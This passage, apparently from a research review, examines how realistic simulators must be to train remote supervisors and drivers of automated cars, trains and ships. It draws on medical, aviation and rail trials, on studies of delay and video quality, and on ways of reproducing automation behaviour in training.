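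In two trials of medical training, expensive simulators showed no clear advantage over much cheaper equipment. Matsumoto's team (2002) had 40 medical students learn to remove stones from the urinary tract, some on surgical training equipment that cost 3,700 Canadian dollars and others on a 20-dollar model made from moulded latex, straws and a cup. Experienced surgeons supervised both groups. When the students then removed a stone from a realistic bench model, the groups did not differ significantly, although the test looked more like the expensive training. De Giovanni, Roberts and Norman (2009) had 37 students listen to recorded heart sounds from either a $75,000 life-sized manikin or a CD player. Six weeks later, the two groups were about equally good at diagnosing real patients.

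La Rochelle's team (2011) made the same kind of comparison for clinical reasoning, with 133 students. Each learned about three conditions, one from a paper case, one from a DVD and one by watching a doctor examine an actor who played the patient. The format made no significant difference. Each student tried all three formats, so an uneven split of good students between groups could not skew the comparison.

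Research on resuscitation gives more support to high fidelity. *Efficacy of high-fidelity simulation in advanced life support training* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) pooled 25 randomised trials with 1,987 trainees. Some trials compared high-fidelity manikins, which can respond to treatment and give feedback on chest compressions, with low-fidelity simulators, and others compared them with teaching that used no simulator. Across both kinds of comparison, trainees who used high-fidelity manikins scored higher at the end of the course, by 0.38 for knowledge and 0.63 for skill. Against low-fidelity simulators alone, the advantage was 0.22 for knowledge (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.35) and 0.36 for skill (0.16 to 0.57).

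Eighteen of the trials compared high fidelity with low. Ten found no significant difference in knowledge or skill at the end of the course, eight found an advantage for high fidelity in at least one of the two, and none found an advantage for low fidelity. This pattern suggests that high fidelity helps somewhat, because if fidelity made no difference, some of the significant results should have favored low fidelity.

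The skill advantage of 0.36 over low-fidelity simulators is probably less reliable than its interval suggests. The advantage over traditional teaching was −0.08, and no average of these two numbers can equal 0.63, so the smaller analyses must have left out some trials with large effects. Zeng and colleagues also list a 2019 trial by Massoth's team as favouring high fidelity on knowledge, although Massoth's team stated in their paper's title that high fidelity was no better and made medical students overconfident. A test of knowledge or skill would miss overconfidence, which could be a serious problem for someone who must decide when to doubt a machine.

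Another review, *Manikin physical realism for resuscitation education* (2025), agrees only in part. In eight randomised trials, realistic manikins had an advantage of 0.66 in a simulated emergency at the end of the course (interval 0.08 to 1.25, from almost nothing to a very large effect). Seven trials showed no significant difference in knowledge. The trials' results varied widely, and their risk of bias was significant. Part of the advantage may also come from familiarity with the equipment, if the simulated emergency used a similar manikin. ILCOR, the international committee on resuscitation, found no studies of what realistic manikins cost or save, so nobody can yet repeat the calculation in the table above for them.

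The advantage may not last. Four of Zeng and colleagues' trials tested knowledge again after three months, when both groups had forgotten a good deal and no longer differed. Two trials found that high-fidelity trainees kept more of their skill at three months, but one that retested trainees after a year found no difference. Zeng and colleagues still wanted evidence from actual resuscitations.

Their results by stage of training fit Alessi's argument loosely. Only residents, who are qualified doctors in specialist training, gained significantly in skill from high fidelity. Zeng and colleagues reported no benefit for first-year students' knowledge, but the estimate was 0.66 with an interval from −0.31 to 1.64. That range includes harm, no effect and a very large benefit, so the result doesn't show whether realism overloads beginners.

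Surgeons can train for keyhole operations in virtual reality or on a box trainer, a plain box with real instruments and a camera. *Effectiveness and implementation of simulation training in obstetric and gynecological surgery education*, a meta-analysis, compared each with conventional teaching. It found a benefit of 0.89 standard deviations for virtual reality and 0.71 for boxes, and the difference was not significant. But the comparison is indirect, because different trials tested the two devices, and the intervals around the figures are wide enough that virtual reality could be better by as much as half a standard deviation. An earlier review by Zendejas and colleagues, covering 219 studies, found similar effects on technique and some advantage for boxes in speed and trainees' satisfaction.

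### Drivers, pilots and mechanics

The result that most favors high fidelity comes from driving. Allen, Park and Cook (2010) trained 554 people aged 14 to 18, each on one of three simulators. The simplest had a single monitor with a 40-degree view, the next had three monitors with a 135-degree view, and the most realistic was an actual car facing a projected road, with images in the side mirrors. Doozandeh reports that the group trained in the real car had the fewest crashes, both in the simulator right after training and on real roads up to 40 months later, and that the three-monitor group did better than the single-monitor group.

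Crashes on real roads are a much better measure than a score at the end of a course. But according to Doozandeh, the researchers "divided" the learners among the simulators, so the groups may have differed from the start. The simulators also differed in how much of the road the learner could see, which matters a great deal for safe driving. A driver with a 40-degree view can't practise looking for a car coming from the side. The advantage may therefore have come from the wider view, and an upholstered seat and a real door might have added nothing.

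A 1967 experiment by Hammerton and Tickner is closer to remote driving. They taught people to control a trolley on a railway using displays of varying realism. More realistic displays led to better and faster transfer, but they were so expensive that Hammerton and Tickner still recommended simple ones for the early stages. Screens have become much cheaper since then, which weakens their reason for economising on displays.

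In flight training, a feature that helps in one exercise may do nothing in another. Lintern, Roscoe and Sivier (1990) found that training with a realistic picture carried over to flying, while training with a symbolic display hardly did. Simulated wind made no difference. A year earlier, Lintern and another team studied practice bombing runs and found that neither a more detailed scene nor a wider view improved accuracy in real flights. These results are consistent if fidelity is treated as a set of separate features rather than a single quantity.

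People may not benefit from a cue they can perceive until they have learned what it means. Meyer, Wong and colleagues (2012), in *Objective Fidelity Evaluation in Multisensory Virtual Environments*, asked people to hold a simulated helicopter level with a moving refuelling target. The engine sound revealed changes in power, and in an earlier experiment people could tell from it whether the helicopter was going up or down. At first, the sound did not help participants track the target. After practice in a reduced simulator, with limited visuals and no motion, they performed better in the full simulator when the sound was present, a benefit that testing only beginners would have missed.

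More realistic training has mostly helped mechanics work faster. In a 1986 study, people who learned to find faults on a physical circuit were quicker than people who learned from a drawing of it. But the test system was much like the physical trainer, so those who learned from the drawing also had to match it to the hardware. Swezey, Perez and Allen (1991) taught fault-finding on a diesel engine with either slides or videotape and found no significant difference, either immediately or a week later. Doozandeh suggests that video helps when a task involves movement, as when soldiers learned to take apart a machine gun, and that the engine task did not involve movement.

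### Railways and ships

There is much less evidence from the industries that employ remote supervisors. US railways need a waiver to replace in-person refresher courses on freight-train brakes with a simple online simulator, so the Federal Railroad Administration commissioned a review. Kourtellis, Staes and Bruzek's *Web-based Simulator Training and Skill Transfer* (2025) draws on rail, shipping, aviation, medicine and other fields. It concludes that low-fidelity training can work as well as high-fidelity training and that fidelity may matter less than the quality and consistency of the teaching.

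The review gives no pooled effects, and some of its references do not support the claims they are cited for. It cites one paper on nursing students for a claim about aviation students in low-fidelity flight simulators, and another paper on nursing students for a claim about engineering students. It also cites Aqel and Ahmad (2014) as evidence that low-fidelity practice carries over to clinical work, but that paper studies the effects of high-fidelity simulation, and Zeng and colleagues list it as clearly favouring high fidelity. Several studies in the review do have results in the direction Kourtellis and colleagues report, but a regulator should check the original studies before relying on the review.

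Most usefully, Kourtellis and colleagues report that a simple simulation can initially give about four times as many practice trials in the same period, because it skips the waiting and walking in a real job. They cite work by Ritter's team (2023) on electronic maintenance, which found that lower fidelity helps most when there is little time to practise, and that full fidelity is nearly as effective when there is plenty. For abnormal situations, the extra practice could matter more than the price of the equipment. In one morning, an agent might meet three emergencies in a replica operation centre or twelve on a laptop.

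Kourtellis and colleagues are cautious about railways and call for research on how well simulator skills transfer to rail maintenance, how long they last and how much fidelity is best. Refreshing brake skills is also easier than training remote train drivers, because the trainees have already done the work on real equipment.

Kim and colleagues similarly describe the relation between fidelity and learning in ship simulators as non-linear. They say full replicas of a ship's bridge suit teamwork, while desktop simulators are easier to set up and adjust but poor for practising cooperation. In their workshops, seven maritime researchers suggested that desktop simulators could have a new use in training for shore control centres. This seems sensible because shore operators work at desks, but it is an opinion, not the result of a comparison.

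*Decision-making during training of a Swedish navy command and control team* (Hindorf, Bäckström and colleagues, 2024) compared training in classrooms with training in a mock ship, but did not compare how much people learned from each. The participants were ten people from the command team of one ship, HSwMS Carlskrona. In the morning, the team dealt with attacks, fires and casualties in classrooms, using magnetic symbols on whiteboards. In the afternoon, they faced the same scenario in a mock ship built from containers, where the rest of the crew carried out their orders. The team rated their own workload, situational awareness and readiness for combat in both settings.

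Three of the 22 comparisons were significant. In both parts of the scenario that Hindorf and colleagues analysed, the team rated the ship's readiness higher in the mock ship than with the whiteboards, and in the second part they found the whiteboards more mentally demanding. With 22 comparisons, about one would be significant by chance even if the settings were identical. Everyone also used the whiteboards first, so they knew what to expect when they used the mock ship in the afternoon, which could explain all three differences.

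The study by Hindorf and colleagues suggests that magnets on a whiteboard can keep experienced officers about as busy as a mock ship, at least by the officers' own account. The researchers concluded that the two settings had comparable benefits, but their data do not support this, because nobody tested whether the team had learned anything in either setting. The whiteboard exercise used the same kind of communication equipment as the mock ship, and instructors played the crew and reported back on each order. These were important functions to keep for a command team, whose work consists largely of receiving reports and giving orders.

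### What "no significant difference" leaves open

Most of the trials that found no difference were too small to detect a modest one. To have an 80% chance of detecting an SMD of 0.36 at the 5% significance level, a trial needs about 120 people in each group. For an SMD of 0.22, it needs about 325 in each group. Matsumoto's team had 40 students in total, which gave them roughly a 20% chance of detecting a true SMD of 0.36. *Approaches to neonatal intubation training* describes a 2022 trial with 28 junior doctors that found no difference between simulators either after training or six to nine months later. That trial had about a 15% chance of detecting an SMD of the same size.

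Small sample sizes do not fully explain the lack of a clear advantage for high fidelity, however. Cheng's 2013 trial of paediatric resuscitation, with 387 people, was the only one of the 18 comparisons with low fidelity in Zeng and colleagues' review that was large enough by this standard. It found no significant difference in knowledge or skill, though the trial was effectively smaller if Cheng's team scored groups and not individuals. *NeoNatalie Versus NeoNatalie Live Simulation for Training Undergraduate Students in Neonatal Resuscitation*, a more recent trial with 143 final-year medical students, also found similar results with the simpler and the more advanced manikin, both for learning the skills and for keeping them in the short term.

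A non-inferiority trial is a better design for anyone who hopes to save money. The researchers decide in advance how much worse the cheap simulator may be, then recruit enough people to rule out a larger shortfall. Gu's team did this in 2017 for non-technical skills and found no significant difference, according to Kourtellis and colleagues. The margin has to suit the job, because a small difference in scores can mean a large difference in mistakes. An agent who gets 98% of school bus questions right makes half as many mistakes as one who gets 96% right.

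"Low fidelity" is also a misleading name for many of the simulators that did well. The CD had low physical fidelity because it left out the body, but it reproduced the heart sounds that the students had to tell apart. Ritchie and colleagues give another example, animal tissue, which looks nothing like a patient but responds to a needle much as a patient's tissue does. They follow Hamstra's team, who call this match between what a simulator does and what the task requires "functional task alignment". In *Reconsidering fidelity in simulation based training*, Hamstra's team recommend that medical educators stop using the word fidelity.

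People could keep using the word "fidelity" if they said which kind they meant, but the recommendation is right about where to spend the money. A laptop simulator that shows the school bus at the quality of the real video, and has the vehicle drive on after a wrong "No", has the same virtue as the CD. One that shows a sharp stock photograph and then displays "Incorrect, try again" is also cheap, but would teach agents that a wrong answer has no consequences. Trials of the first kind of simulator don't show that the second kind works. To find out which functions matter, Doozandeh proposes starting from video recordings of experts at work. For remote supervisors, designers would also need the engineers' account of the automation, because even an expert may never have seen some of its failures.

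Most of the tests examined a known procedure soon after people had practised it. Resuscitation is a rare emergency for many trainees, but on a course they know that the patient is about to collapse, and Ritchie and colleagues note that this makes them more vigilant than they would be at work. A remote supervisor's difficulty is often noticing that an ordinary-looking request is not ordinary. A simulator could train people very well in a response without teaching them when to use it.

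The best evidence on unfamiliar faults supports simple simulators, but it is old. In 1981 Rouse reported eight experiments on fault-finding. In the simplest version, trainees saw a network of circles joined by arrows and had to find the broken circle in as few tests as possible. Each circle passed on a 1 if it was working and all its inputs were 1, and otherwise a 0. A second version added feedback loops and another kind of component, and the most realistic version simulated specific equipment with gauges and a control panel. Practice on the two abstract versions improved performance on various other fault-finding tasks, apparently because trainees had learned a way of narrowing down causes that did not depend on any one machine.

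That result is promising for unforeseen faults, and it fits Bainbridge's preference for teaching general strategies. But Rouse's trainees knew the rules that governed the circles. A robotaxi agent may not know what the car can detect, and practice with circles will not teach her that it might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping. She needs both the general strategy and the particular facts, and she can discover those facts by practice only in a simulator that reproduces the automation faithfully.

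Some researchers go further and blame realism itself for poor handling of emergencies. Dahlstrom's team (2009) examined several airline accidents, including the loss of Swissair 111 in 1998, and argued that training had concentrated on lifelike scenery and neglected adapting to trouble. That is a reasonable worry about how airlines spent their money and instructors' time, but accident histories can't show that the same crews would have done better after practice on simpler simulators. Instructors can also invent unfamiliar problems in a realistic simulator.

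None of these comparisons varied how faithfully a simulator copied the behaviour of automation, which probably matters most for a remote supervisor. In 2020 Roberts and Stanton reviewed simulator fidelity broadly and still called for research on using simulators to train operators to use automation. A good trial would be hard to run even for a large company. Waymo's 11,760 agent-hours a week correspond to about 300 people working 40 hours each, and two groups of 120 would take most of them. Testing each agent on many scenarios would give steadier scores, so fewer agents would be needed. Both groups could use the same laptop, with a simulated car that makes the real car's mistakes for one group and always behaves sensibly for the other.

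## What a simulator of a remote workstation must reproduce

A remote supervisor's desk is easy to reproduce, but the conditions the supervisor works under are harder. The video is late and compressed, no sound or motion comes from the machine, and the automation may respond in unexpected ways. A good simulator reproduces these shortcomings. If the real cameras make a red signal look yellow, the simulated video should too. The seat should not tilt or shake, because drivers would learn to rely on a cue that the real desk doesn't give them.

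### Driving a train from 120 kilometres away

The NS trial shows which of these shortcomings trouble experienced drivers. *Results of GoA1 remote controlled stabling* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) describes 92 remote runs between June and September 2025. Drivers at a desk in Utrecht controlled an empty regional train about 120 km away, mostly between Hengelo and Enschede. They covered about 750 km in just over 18 hours of driving, at up to 125 km/h, on a line shared with passenger and freight trains. Each test day, a new remote driver made three training runs and then four to seven study runs.

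The picture usually took 150 to 200 milliseconds to get from the camera to the screen, with occasional peaks of 1.2 seconds. The worst network trouble was during a festival near Enschede station, when 17,500 visitors overloaded the mobile network and the connection repeatedly failed. Otherwise, all the drivers quickly learned to accelerate, brake and follow the signals, and the staff on the train felt the driving was safe.

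The drivers found it harder to stop in the right place. At Kennispark, the station between the two towns, they had to stop at a sign beside the track. Most came close, but some missed it by more than 20 metres. Braakman and colleagues give the average distance as 0.3 metres, which could be misleading because the researchers recorded stops short of the sign as positive and stops beyond it as negative. If they averaged those values, a train 20 metres short and another 20 metres past would average zero. At Enschede, where the track ends at a buffer, drivers often thought they were closer to the buffer than they were.

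In their summary, Braakman and colleagues count one safety-related intervention by the safety driver on board, but their detailed results describe two. One remote driver failed to recognise a flashing yellow signal, which warns that the track ahead may be occupied. Another did not brake enough for a red signal. He had just passed a yellow signal, which was very unusual on that route. He had braked slightly, as the train protection system required, but later said he had not consciously registered the yellow signal. He hesitated over the next signal, decided it was yellow and announced this to the staff on the train. By the time he realised it was red, the safety driver was already braking, and the train stopped at a safe distance.

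The researchers blamed tiredness, expectation, unfamiliarity with the system and the difficulty of telling red from yellow. The driver added that a compliment on his progress had made him overconfident. The colour problem is the most useful of these for a simulator designer because it has a technical cause. NS used fast cameras to keep the delay short, and these reproduce colours less reliably. At some exposure settings, a steady lamp also seemed to flicker or go out, which matters because a flashing yellow has its own meaning on this railway. A simulator with clean computer graphics would have neither problem, so drivers would practise trusting colours that they ought to doubt. Recordings from the train's own cameras would be cheaper and more accurate.

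In a small side experiment, the safety driver in the cab recognised signals earlier than the remote driver. Simulated signals therefore need to become readable at the same distance as on the remote driver's real screen. The train also had a system that warns the driver when she is braking too little for a red signal. It raised two alerts during the trial, but only in the cab. A simulator that sounded this alarm at the desk would give remote drivers help they would not get in service.

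Three drivers had to make more effort than was comfortable to take in information, and this did not improve over the day. Braakman and colleagues describe seven drivers' answers on motion sickness. Two had no symptoms, three had some discomfort that might have had other causes, and two had minor complaints across eight to ten symptoms. The trainers also saw noticeable fatigue after about four hours, including breaks, as Braakman and colleagues had reported with the course materials. NS drivers normally work shifts of eight to ten hours.

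Everyone in the trial was new to remote driving, and the desk was a prototype. The results show how hard ordinary driving from a desk can be, and a simulator must reproduce at least that difficulty. They give little information about abnormal situations because the researchers chose not to stage any faults or emergencies.

### A familiar lever with an unfamiliar response

The brake lever at the desk was modelled on the one in the cab, but its lowest setting braked the train harder than the cab lever's did. The trainers believed this was why drivers had trouble judging how to brake from high speed to a stop. Years of habit and the lever's appearance led drivers to expect the same response as in the cab, and the written briefing had told them that the lever worked the same way.

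This is high physical fidelity combined with low functional fidelity. It may well be worse than a lever that looks different, since people at least know to be careful with an unfamiliar control. The same mismatch could arise between a simulator and the live desk. Engineers can check for it by recording how hard the train brakes at each lever position and how quickly the brakes respond, then comparing both with the simulator.

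The dead-man switch, which checks that the driver is alert, had moved from a pedal to a hand button. NS drivers work the pedal almost without thinking, and at the desk a message on a screen also replaced the usual warning light. With these changes, the train made so many unwanted emergency stops that the safety driver took over the switch after the first day. This made the trial workable, but it also relieved the remote drivers of a task they would have on a train with nobody on board. Their workload on such a train could be higher than the trial suggests.

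Several drivers reached 132 km/h where the limit was 125. They said they missed the forces and other physical cues by which they normally judge speed. The view from the desk also confused them, because the train seemed to move at a different speed through the zoom camera than through the wide-angle one. They had to look at the speedometer more often, which took attention away from the track. Braakman and colleagues report that 57.9% of the remote car drivers whom Hans and Adamy studied in Las Vegas also found braking challenging.

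Drivers found distance hard to judge, partly because the cameras did not cover the right front side of the train, so the stop sign left the picture before the train reached it. They used objects on the platform as markers instead. Those who knew the line well knew where to zoom in for signals and hazards, while others drove more cautiously or spent longer searching. A simulator for this job therefore needs to reproduce the real line and its landmarks. An invented landscape would prevent experienced drivers from using their knowledge of the line, and might make them look less skilled than they are.

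During the training runs, staff on the train told the drivers how far they had stopped from the target, and the drivers used this to improve. A simulator can give the exact distance after every stop. Trainers should stop giving this feedback before the end of the course, because in service nobody will be on the train to report the distance.

### Missing sound and motion

Braakman and colleagues summarise three earlier NS simulator experiments on delay, image presentation and the absence of touch and sound. In their more detailed account, they report a higher workload when touch and sound were both missing, but no sign of a "severe decrease" in performance. The NS researchers concluded that drivers were working harder to get the same result, and warned that performance might suffer on longer journeys. Elsewhere, Braakman and colleagues write that the lack of touch and sound did not affect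 task performance, which seems to contradict the drivers' complaints about missing physical cues.

Both sets of results show extra effort, so they are closer than they first appear. The live drivers also exceeded speed limits and misjudged stops, but the trial cannot show that the missing sound and motion were the reason. The desk also differed from the cab in its cameras, brake lever and dead-man switch, and no group drove with sound and motion restored. The lever alone could account for some of the bad stops.

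The conditions compared in the simulator might also have been too similar. An office simulator can play motor noise or shake a seat, but it can't reproduce the long, steady push a driver feels as a train slows from 125 km/h. If NS's simulator had this limitation, even the drivers who received touch and sound were missing the most useful cue, and removing the rest would make little difference. Delay is a less likely explanation, because the simulator studies found no serious effect up to 600 milliseconds, three times the usual upper value in the live trial.

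*Human Factors evaluation of a tablet-based train remote control* (Naumann and Adam, 2025) reports tests with 36 people of a tablet intended as a simple fallback for automated trains in Germany. Ten of them, all train drivers or attendants, drove a real train on a public line, first from the cab and then from the passenger compartment. In the compartment they could still feel and hear the train but could see the track only on the tablet, which helps to separate the effect of losing a direct view from that of losing motion. They rated their situation awareness lower there and found it harder to maintain. Restoring sound and motion to a remote desk would therefore not fully restore situation awareness.

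Another 13 people used the tablet on a test track, where they also drove from a control centre about a kilometre away. Their average workload rating at the control centre was 110 on a scale where 100 is ideal, compared with 105 in the cab and 103 in the compartment. These differences are small compared with the spread of the ratings. The control centre had long delays and video faults, and everyone drove from it last, so the result is weak evidence about motion.

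The remaining 13 had driven a model locomotive with a camera on it, a very cheap simulator. They rated the tablet's usability at about 70 out of 100, compared with 60 to 65 from the groups with real trains, so a simple rehearsal can make a workstation seem easier to use than it is. Naumann and Adam suggest that the real version scored lower partly because its controls and camera views were more complicated and partly because users were responsible for a real train.

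But the model railway also showed that drivers needed a way to tell when the picture had frozen. The later version displayed a time stamp that turned red when the video was late. To teach people to use the time stamp, a simulator has to freeze the picture while the simulated train keeps moving. If the exercise pauses whenever the connection fails, trainees may learn that a lost connection gives them time to think.

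### Delay and compressed video

People can adapt to a delay without noticing it. In *Operating in the Unknown*, Jernberg and Andersson (2025) of the Swedish road research institute VTI reported on 114 people who drove through simulated towns and countryside with delays between 74 and 289 milliseconds. The researchers concealed the delay from 88 of them, and only three of these said they had noticed one. Others complained of stiff brakes or oversensitive steering, but their complaints did not match the changes in delay. People whose delay grew during the session tended to blame tiredness, and those whose delay shrank tended to credit their own learning.

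Participants who knew about the delay drove about as well as those who did not. Knowing about it might still matter in service, because an operator who mistakes a slow connection for faulty brakes will report the wrong problem. Trainees could drive with several delays shown on screen, then with the delay hidden, and decide whether the link or the vehicle is at fault.

In another experiment, 18 people drove a real vehicle on a test track from a laboratory 36 km away. Most noticed that something had changed at the longest delay, 495 milliseconds, though one person noticed no difference at all. This group expected some delay because they knew the vehicle was real and far away.

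The delay a driver can manage depends on the speed and the task. For *When no one is behind the wheel*, Sauvain interviewed the leaders of a Swiss study of minimum requirements for remote driving. They found that delays of up to 850 milliseconds caused no significant loss of steering precision at up to 6 km/h, and that drivers could still manoeuvre at 1,000 to 1,250 milliseconds if they concentrated harder. In 850 milliseconds, a vehicle moves 1.4 metres at 6 km/h but almost 12 metres at 50 km/h, and the Swiss team did not test speeds as high as that. In a 2019 experiment by Neumeier's team, a delay of 150 milliseconds made no significant difference, but 300 milliseconds clearly impaired driving in complex tasks such as steering around pylons.

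The Swiss researchers also said that delay has virtually no effect on safety when the operator only assists the vehicle. That is reasonable for a delay of a fraction of a second, but not for one of several seconds. An operator could approve a turn because the picture shows an empty crossing, when a child has since stepped onto it. A simulator for assistance can ignore small differences in delay, but it should sometimes show a picture that is several seconds old.

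Delay and poor video usually occur together on a weak mobile connection. Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026), in *Driving Through the Network*, tested the combination with 25 people in a driving simulator in Munich. They added 100 or 300 milliseconds of delay and sent the video at 500 or 2,000 kilobits per second. A best-case condition had no added delay and a much sharper picture, at 9,000 kilobits per second.

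Even in the best case, the simulator took about 413 milliseconds to show the result of a steering movement, so the conditions labelled 100 and 300 milliseconds had total delays of roughly 500 and 700 milliseconds. Training designers could easily make the same mistake by adding the live network's delay to a simulator that already has its own. They also need to measure the same delay in the simulator and the live system. NS timed the picture from camera to screen, whereas the Munich team timed the full delay from the steering movement to the visible response, which is what a driver experiences.

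With 300 milliseconds of added delay and the better of the two reduced video qualities, average speed stayed within 2 km/h of the best case. The researchers could not show this for the poorer video. Drivers corrected their steering more often at the longer delay. They also crashed 2.3 times as often, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.69 to 7.55, so the true effect may be anything from a modest decrease to a very large increase. Average speed was a poor guide to safety in this study, and a simulator test that relied on it could pass drivers who were struggling to steer.

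Trautmannsheimer and colleagues found little sign that delay and poor video together harmed driving more than the sum of their separate effects, and they recommend treating the two as largely independent. The study had 25 participants and few crashes, so it could easily have missed such an effect. They also recommend monitoring drivers' hearts to detect overload, but their table contradicts itself by showing increases in both heart rate and the time between beats. Until someone resolves this, their heart measurements are not a sound basis for deciding how much impairment trainees can take.

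They also describe a 2022 experiment by Hoffmann's team relevant to operators who only answer questions. Heavy compression slowed people's reactions, but they noticed the worse picture at milder compression, before their performance measurably dropped. An operator's sense that a picture is poor may therefore be a useful early warning. Simulators should include some pictures so bad that the operator should refuse to answer, and others that look unpleasant but are still usable.

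### The automation inside the simulator

Designers can reproduce the automation's decisions by scripting them, building a simplified model or running the software that the vehicle uses in service. Each can give operators a false mental model in a different way.

A script sets out beforehand what will happen. The Munich simulator, for example, had a broken level-crossing gate that opened for 20 seconds and closed for 10. Scripts are easy to produce and give every trainee the same event, so scores are comparable. But trainees learn the script. After a few laps in the Swedish simulator, participants remembered where the hazards were, and one braked everywhere a car could appear. A scripted vehicle can also respond only to what its author expected. If the script doesn't cover a trainee who fails to answer, the car may wait, and the trainee may conclude that real cars wait too.

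A simplified model follows rules, such as braking for any solid object within a certain distance, so it can respond to whatever the trainee does. Its weakness is that it behaves more consistently than the real software. If engineers added a rule based on the British car that braked for exhaust smoke, the simulated car would brake for every cloud of smoke, while the real software might brake for some and ignore others. Trainees would learn to expect the same consistency from the real car. Instructors can reduce this problem by telling trainees which rules are simplifications, and by varying the outcome when the real behaviour varies.

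The operational software should make the most realistic decisions, but only if it receives realistic data. Simulated camera images may be cleaner than real ones, so software that sometimes misreads a school bus in the street might recognise every bus in the simulator. Trainees would then trust the software too much, even though they had trained with the real version. Recordings from real vehicles avoid this problem, but once the trainee's answer makes the car move differently than it did in the recording, the recorded view no longer matches the car's position.

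An exercise for a robotaxi agent would probably work best if it showed a recorded scene up to the moment of her answer, then switched to a simulation of what the car does next. A script is enough to teach that a car may drive on after a wrong "No". Running the operational software is worth the effort when the engineers cannot predict how the car will behave, or when several cars affect one another.

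A software update to the real system can make any of these simulators inaccurate as soon as it is installed. An exercise written before Waymo's August 2025 release would have shown a car waiting for a school bus as intended, but after the release some real cars no longer did. Agents who then practised on that exercise would have grown more confident in a behaviour that had just become less reliable. Running the operational software in the simulator solves this only if the training copy is updated on the same day as the fleet. New cameras can also make a simulator inaccurate, because they change what operators see.

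Exercises therefore need to be labelled with a software version, just as statements about the automation do. Trainers can also keep a fixed set of incidents from service. Before each release reaches the fleet, engineers run the new software on these incidents and compare its behaviour with the simulator's. Where the two differ, trainers withdraw or correct the exercise and tell operators what has changed. Operators with a well-practised expectation may need more than a written notice, such as a short exercise in which that expectation is wrong.

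### From a ship's bridge to a shore control centre

Maritime schools already have simulators that calculate how a ship responds to wind, current and its propellers, and that show other traffic on radar. A shore operator needs all of this. But a 240-degree display like the one the Oslo pilots used would give her a wide, sharp and immediate picture that she will not have ashore. The simulator should instead show the ship's camera feeds, including their blind spots, spray on the lens and poor performance at night.

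Small delays matter less for ships than for cars. At 12 knots, a ship moves about three metres in half a second, which is unimportant in open water. At one knot, close to a quay, it moves only about 25 centimetres. Long interruptions are much more serious, because a ship at 12 knots covers 370 metres in a minute and cannot stop quickly. Simulator designers would do better to spend their effort on interruptions that last minutes than on reproducing the exact delay.

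When the data link is interrupted, the simulated ship must carry on under its own automation, which simulators built for crews on board may not include. The instructor must also be able to disable the radar or the data link separately, with the operator's screen looking the same in either case, so that trainees can practise working out which has failed.

Virtual-reality headsets could show trainees what an officer on the bridge would see and let them compare this with the camera feeds. They are less suitable for practising the job itself, unless the control centre also uses headsets, because they let trainees look around more freely than fixed cameras do. The argument for adapting maritime simulators in these ways is based on an analysis of the work rather than a comparison of simulators.

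### Which features each job needs

An operator who does more than one kind of work needs the features for each. The last column of the table rates the evidence that these features affect job performance. Evidence that practising with them improves later performance in service is weaker still, because none of the studies in this section measured it.

| Work | What must match | What designers may simplify | Strength of the evidence |
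|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Which events raise an alarm and which do not; how a frozen picture or lost link looks; the number of machines and the long quiet periods | Steering and brake controls; detailed vehicle movement; small delays | Weak. The tablet tests support showing when a picture has frozen, but the rest comes from analysing the job |
| Remote assistance | The wording of requests; what the automation does after a right, wrong, late or missing answer; video quality; outdated pictures | The feel of controls; delays of a fraction of a second; the appearance of the room | Moderate for video quality, from reaction-time tests. Weak for the automation's behaviour, which rests on incidents such as the one in Austin |
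| Direct remote control | Total delay from control to picture; brake and steering response; camera position, colour and sharpness; the dead-man switch; what happens when the link fails | The appearance of the room; any sound or motion that the real desk also lacks | Moderate for delay, from several experiments. Weak to moderate for controls and cameras, mainly from the NS trial, which had no comparison group |

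## Experiments on training with automation failures

A simulator that reproduces the real automation's mistakes costs more to build and maintain than one whose automation always works correctly. The expense is easiest to justify if experiencing those mistakes helps operators understand the automation better. In experiments, people who have experienced a failure tend to check the automation more thoroughly, and in one experiment far fewer of them missed the next failure of the same kind. It is much less clear whether they also understand the automation better, because researchers who staged failures for only some participants mostly measured checking and errors, while those who tested knowledge mostly varied something else.

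### Finding out what an operator believes

Researchers cannot observe a mental model directly, so they infer it from what people say and do. The cheapest method is a questionnaire on the system's limits, which might ask whether a car will stop for a flooded lane. It measures what a person can state when asked, but the questions also give hints. An agent who would never have thought of water during a busy shift can tell from the question that water matters.

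Trust questionnaires do not test how well people understand automation, even when they include items on understanding. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, asked British rail signallers about nine aspects of their trust in software that sets routes for trains, and understanding emerged as the strongest. The signallers were rating their own understanding, so a high rating does not show that they could correctly predict what the software would do next.

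Predictions are a better test of understanding. The researcher pauses a scene and asks what the automation will do, and an engineer can mark the answer right or wrong. A person may get one scene right by guessing or by remembering a similar case, so a good test uses pairs of scenes that look alike but differ in the feature that the automation responds to, such as a street with exhaust smoke and the same street without it.

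Researchers can also interrupt a task to ask what the automation is doing at that moment. Pradhan, Hungund and colleagues (2022) used both kinds of question with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a gap behind the vehicle in front. Trained drivers gained knowledge of the system (their mental model) and were more aware of its current state (their situation awareness) than untrained drivers.

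Checking behaviour is harder to interpret. An operator who often opens the raw data may know where the automation is weak, or she may be anxious, conscientious or not very busy. Complacency is also hard to measure. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, it is generally defined as monitoring less often than one should and performing worse as a result. But researchers have often measured complacency by whether the operator missed a failure or noticed it late, so they cannot then use complacency to explain the miss or the delay. Counting how often operators look at the data before a failure avoids this circularity.

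Researchers can learn more from a trainee's response to a new fault if the right response follows from something she should know and nobody has taught her the procedure. She may still have found it by trial and error, so researchers need to see how she found it, either by counting unnecessary steps or by asking her to think aloud.

The time a driver needs to take over from an automated car mainly measures performance, since a driver can take the wheel quickly without understanding why the automation disengaged. Training programmes also differ in whether they aim to improve understanding or behaviour, and a course could achieve one without the other. Krampell, Solís-Marcos and Hjälmdahl (2019), in *Driving automation state-of-mind*, treated training as a way to develop drivers' mental models rapidly. Roberts, Hanson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of a 3M (mistakes, mentoring, and mastery)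 training program*, aimed to determine how training affects drivers' behaviour with automation that they must supervise.

### Explaining how a device works

*The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (Kieras and Bovair, 1983) describes the classic experiment on understanding a machine, which involved no automation. Forty people learned to make one light flash using a panel of switches, buttons and lights, and all of them got the same practice with faults. Half first studied an explanation borrowed from *Star Trek*, with a diagram, and had to pass a test on it. In this explanation, the panel fired a spaceship's phasers, and power flowed through a booster into two accumulators, either of which could supply the phasers. The other half learned only which controls to operate.

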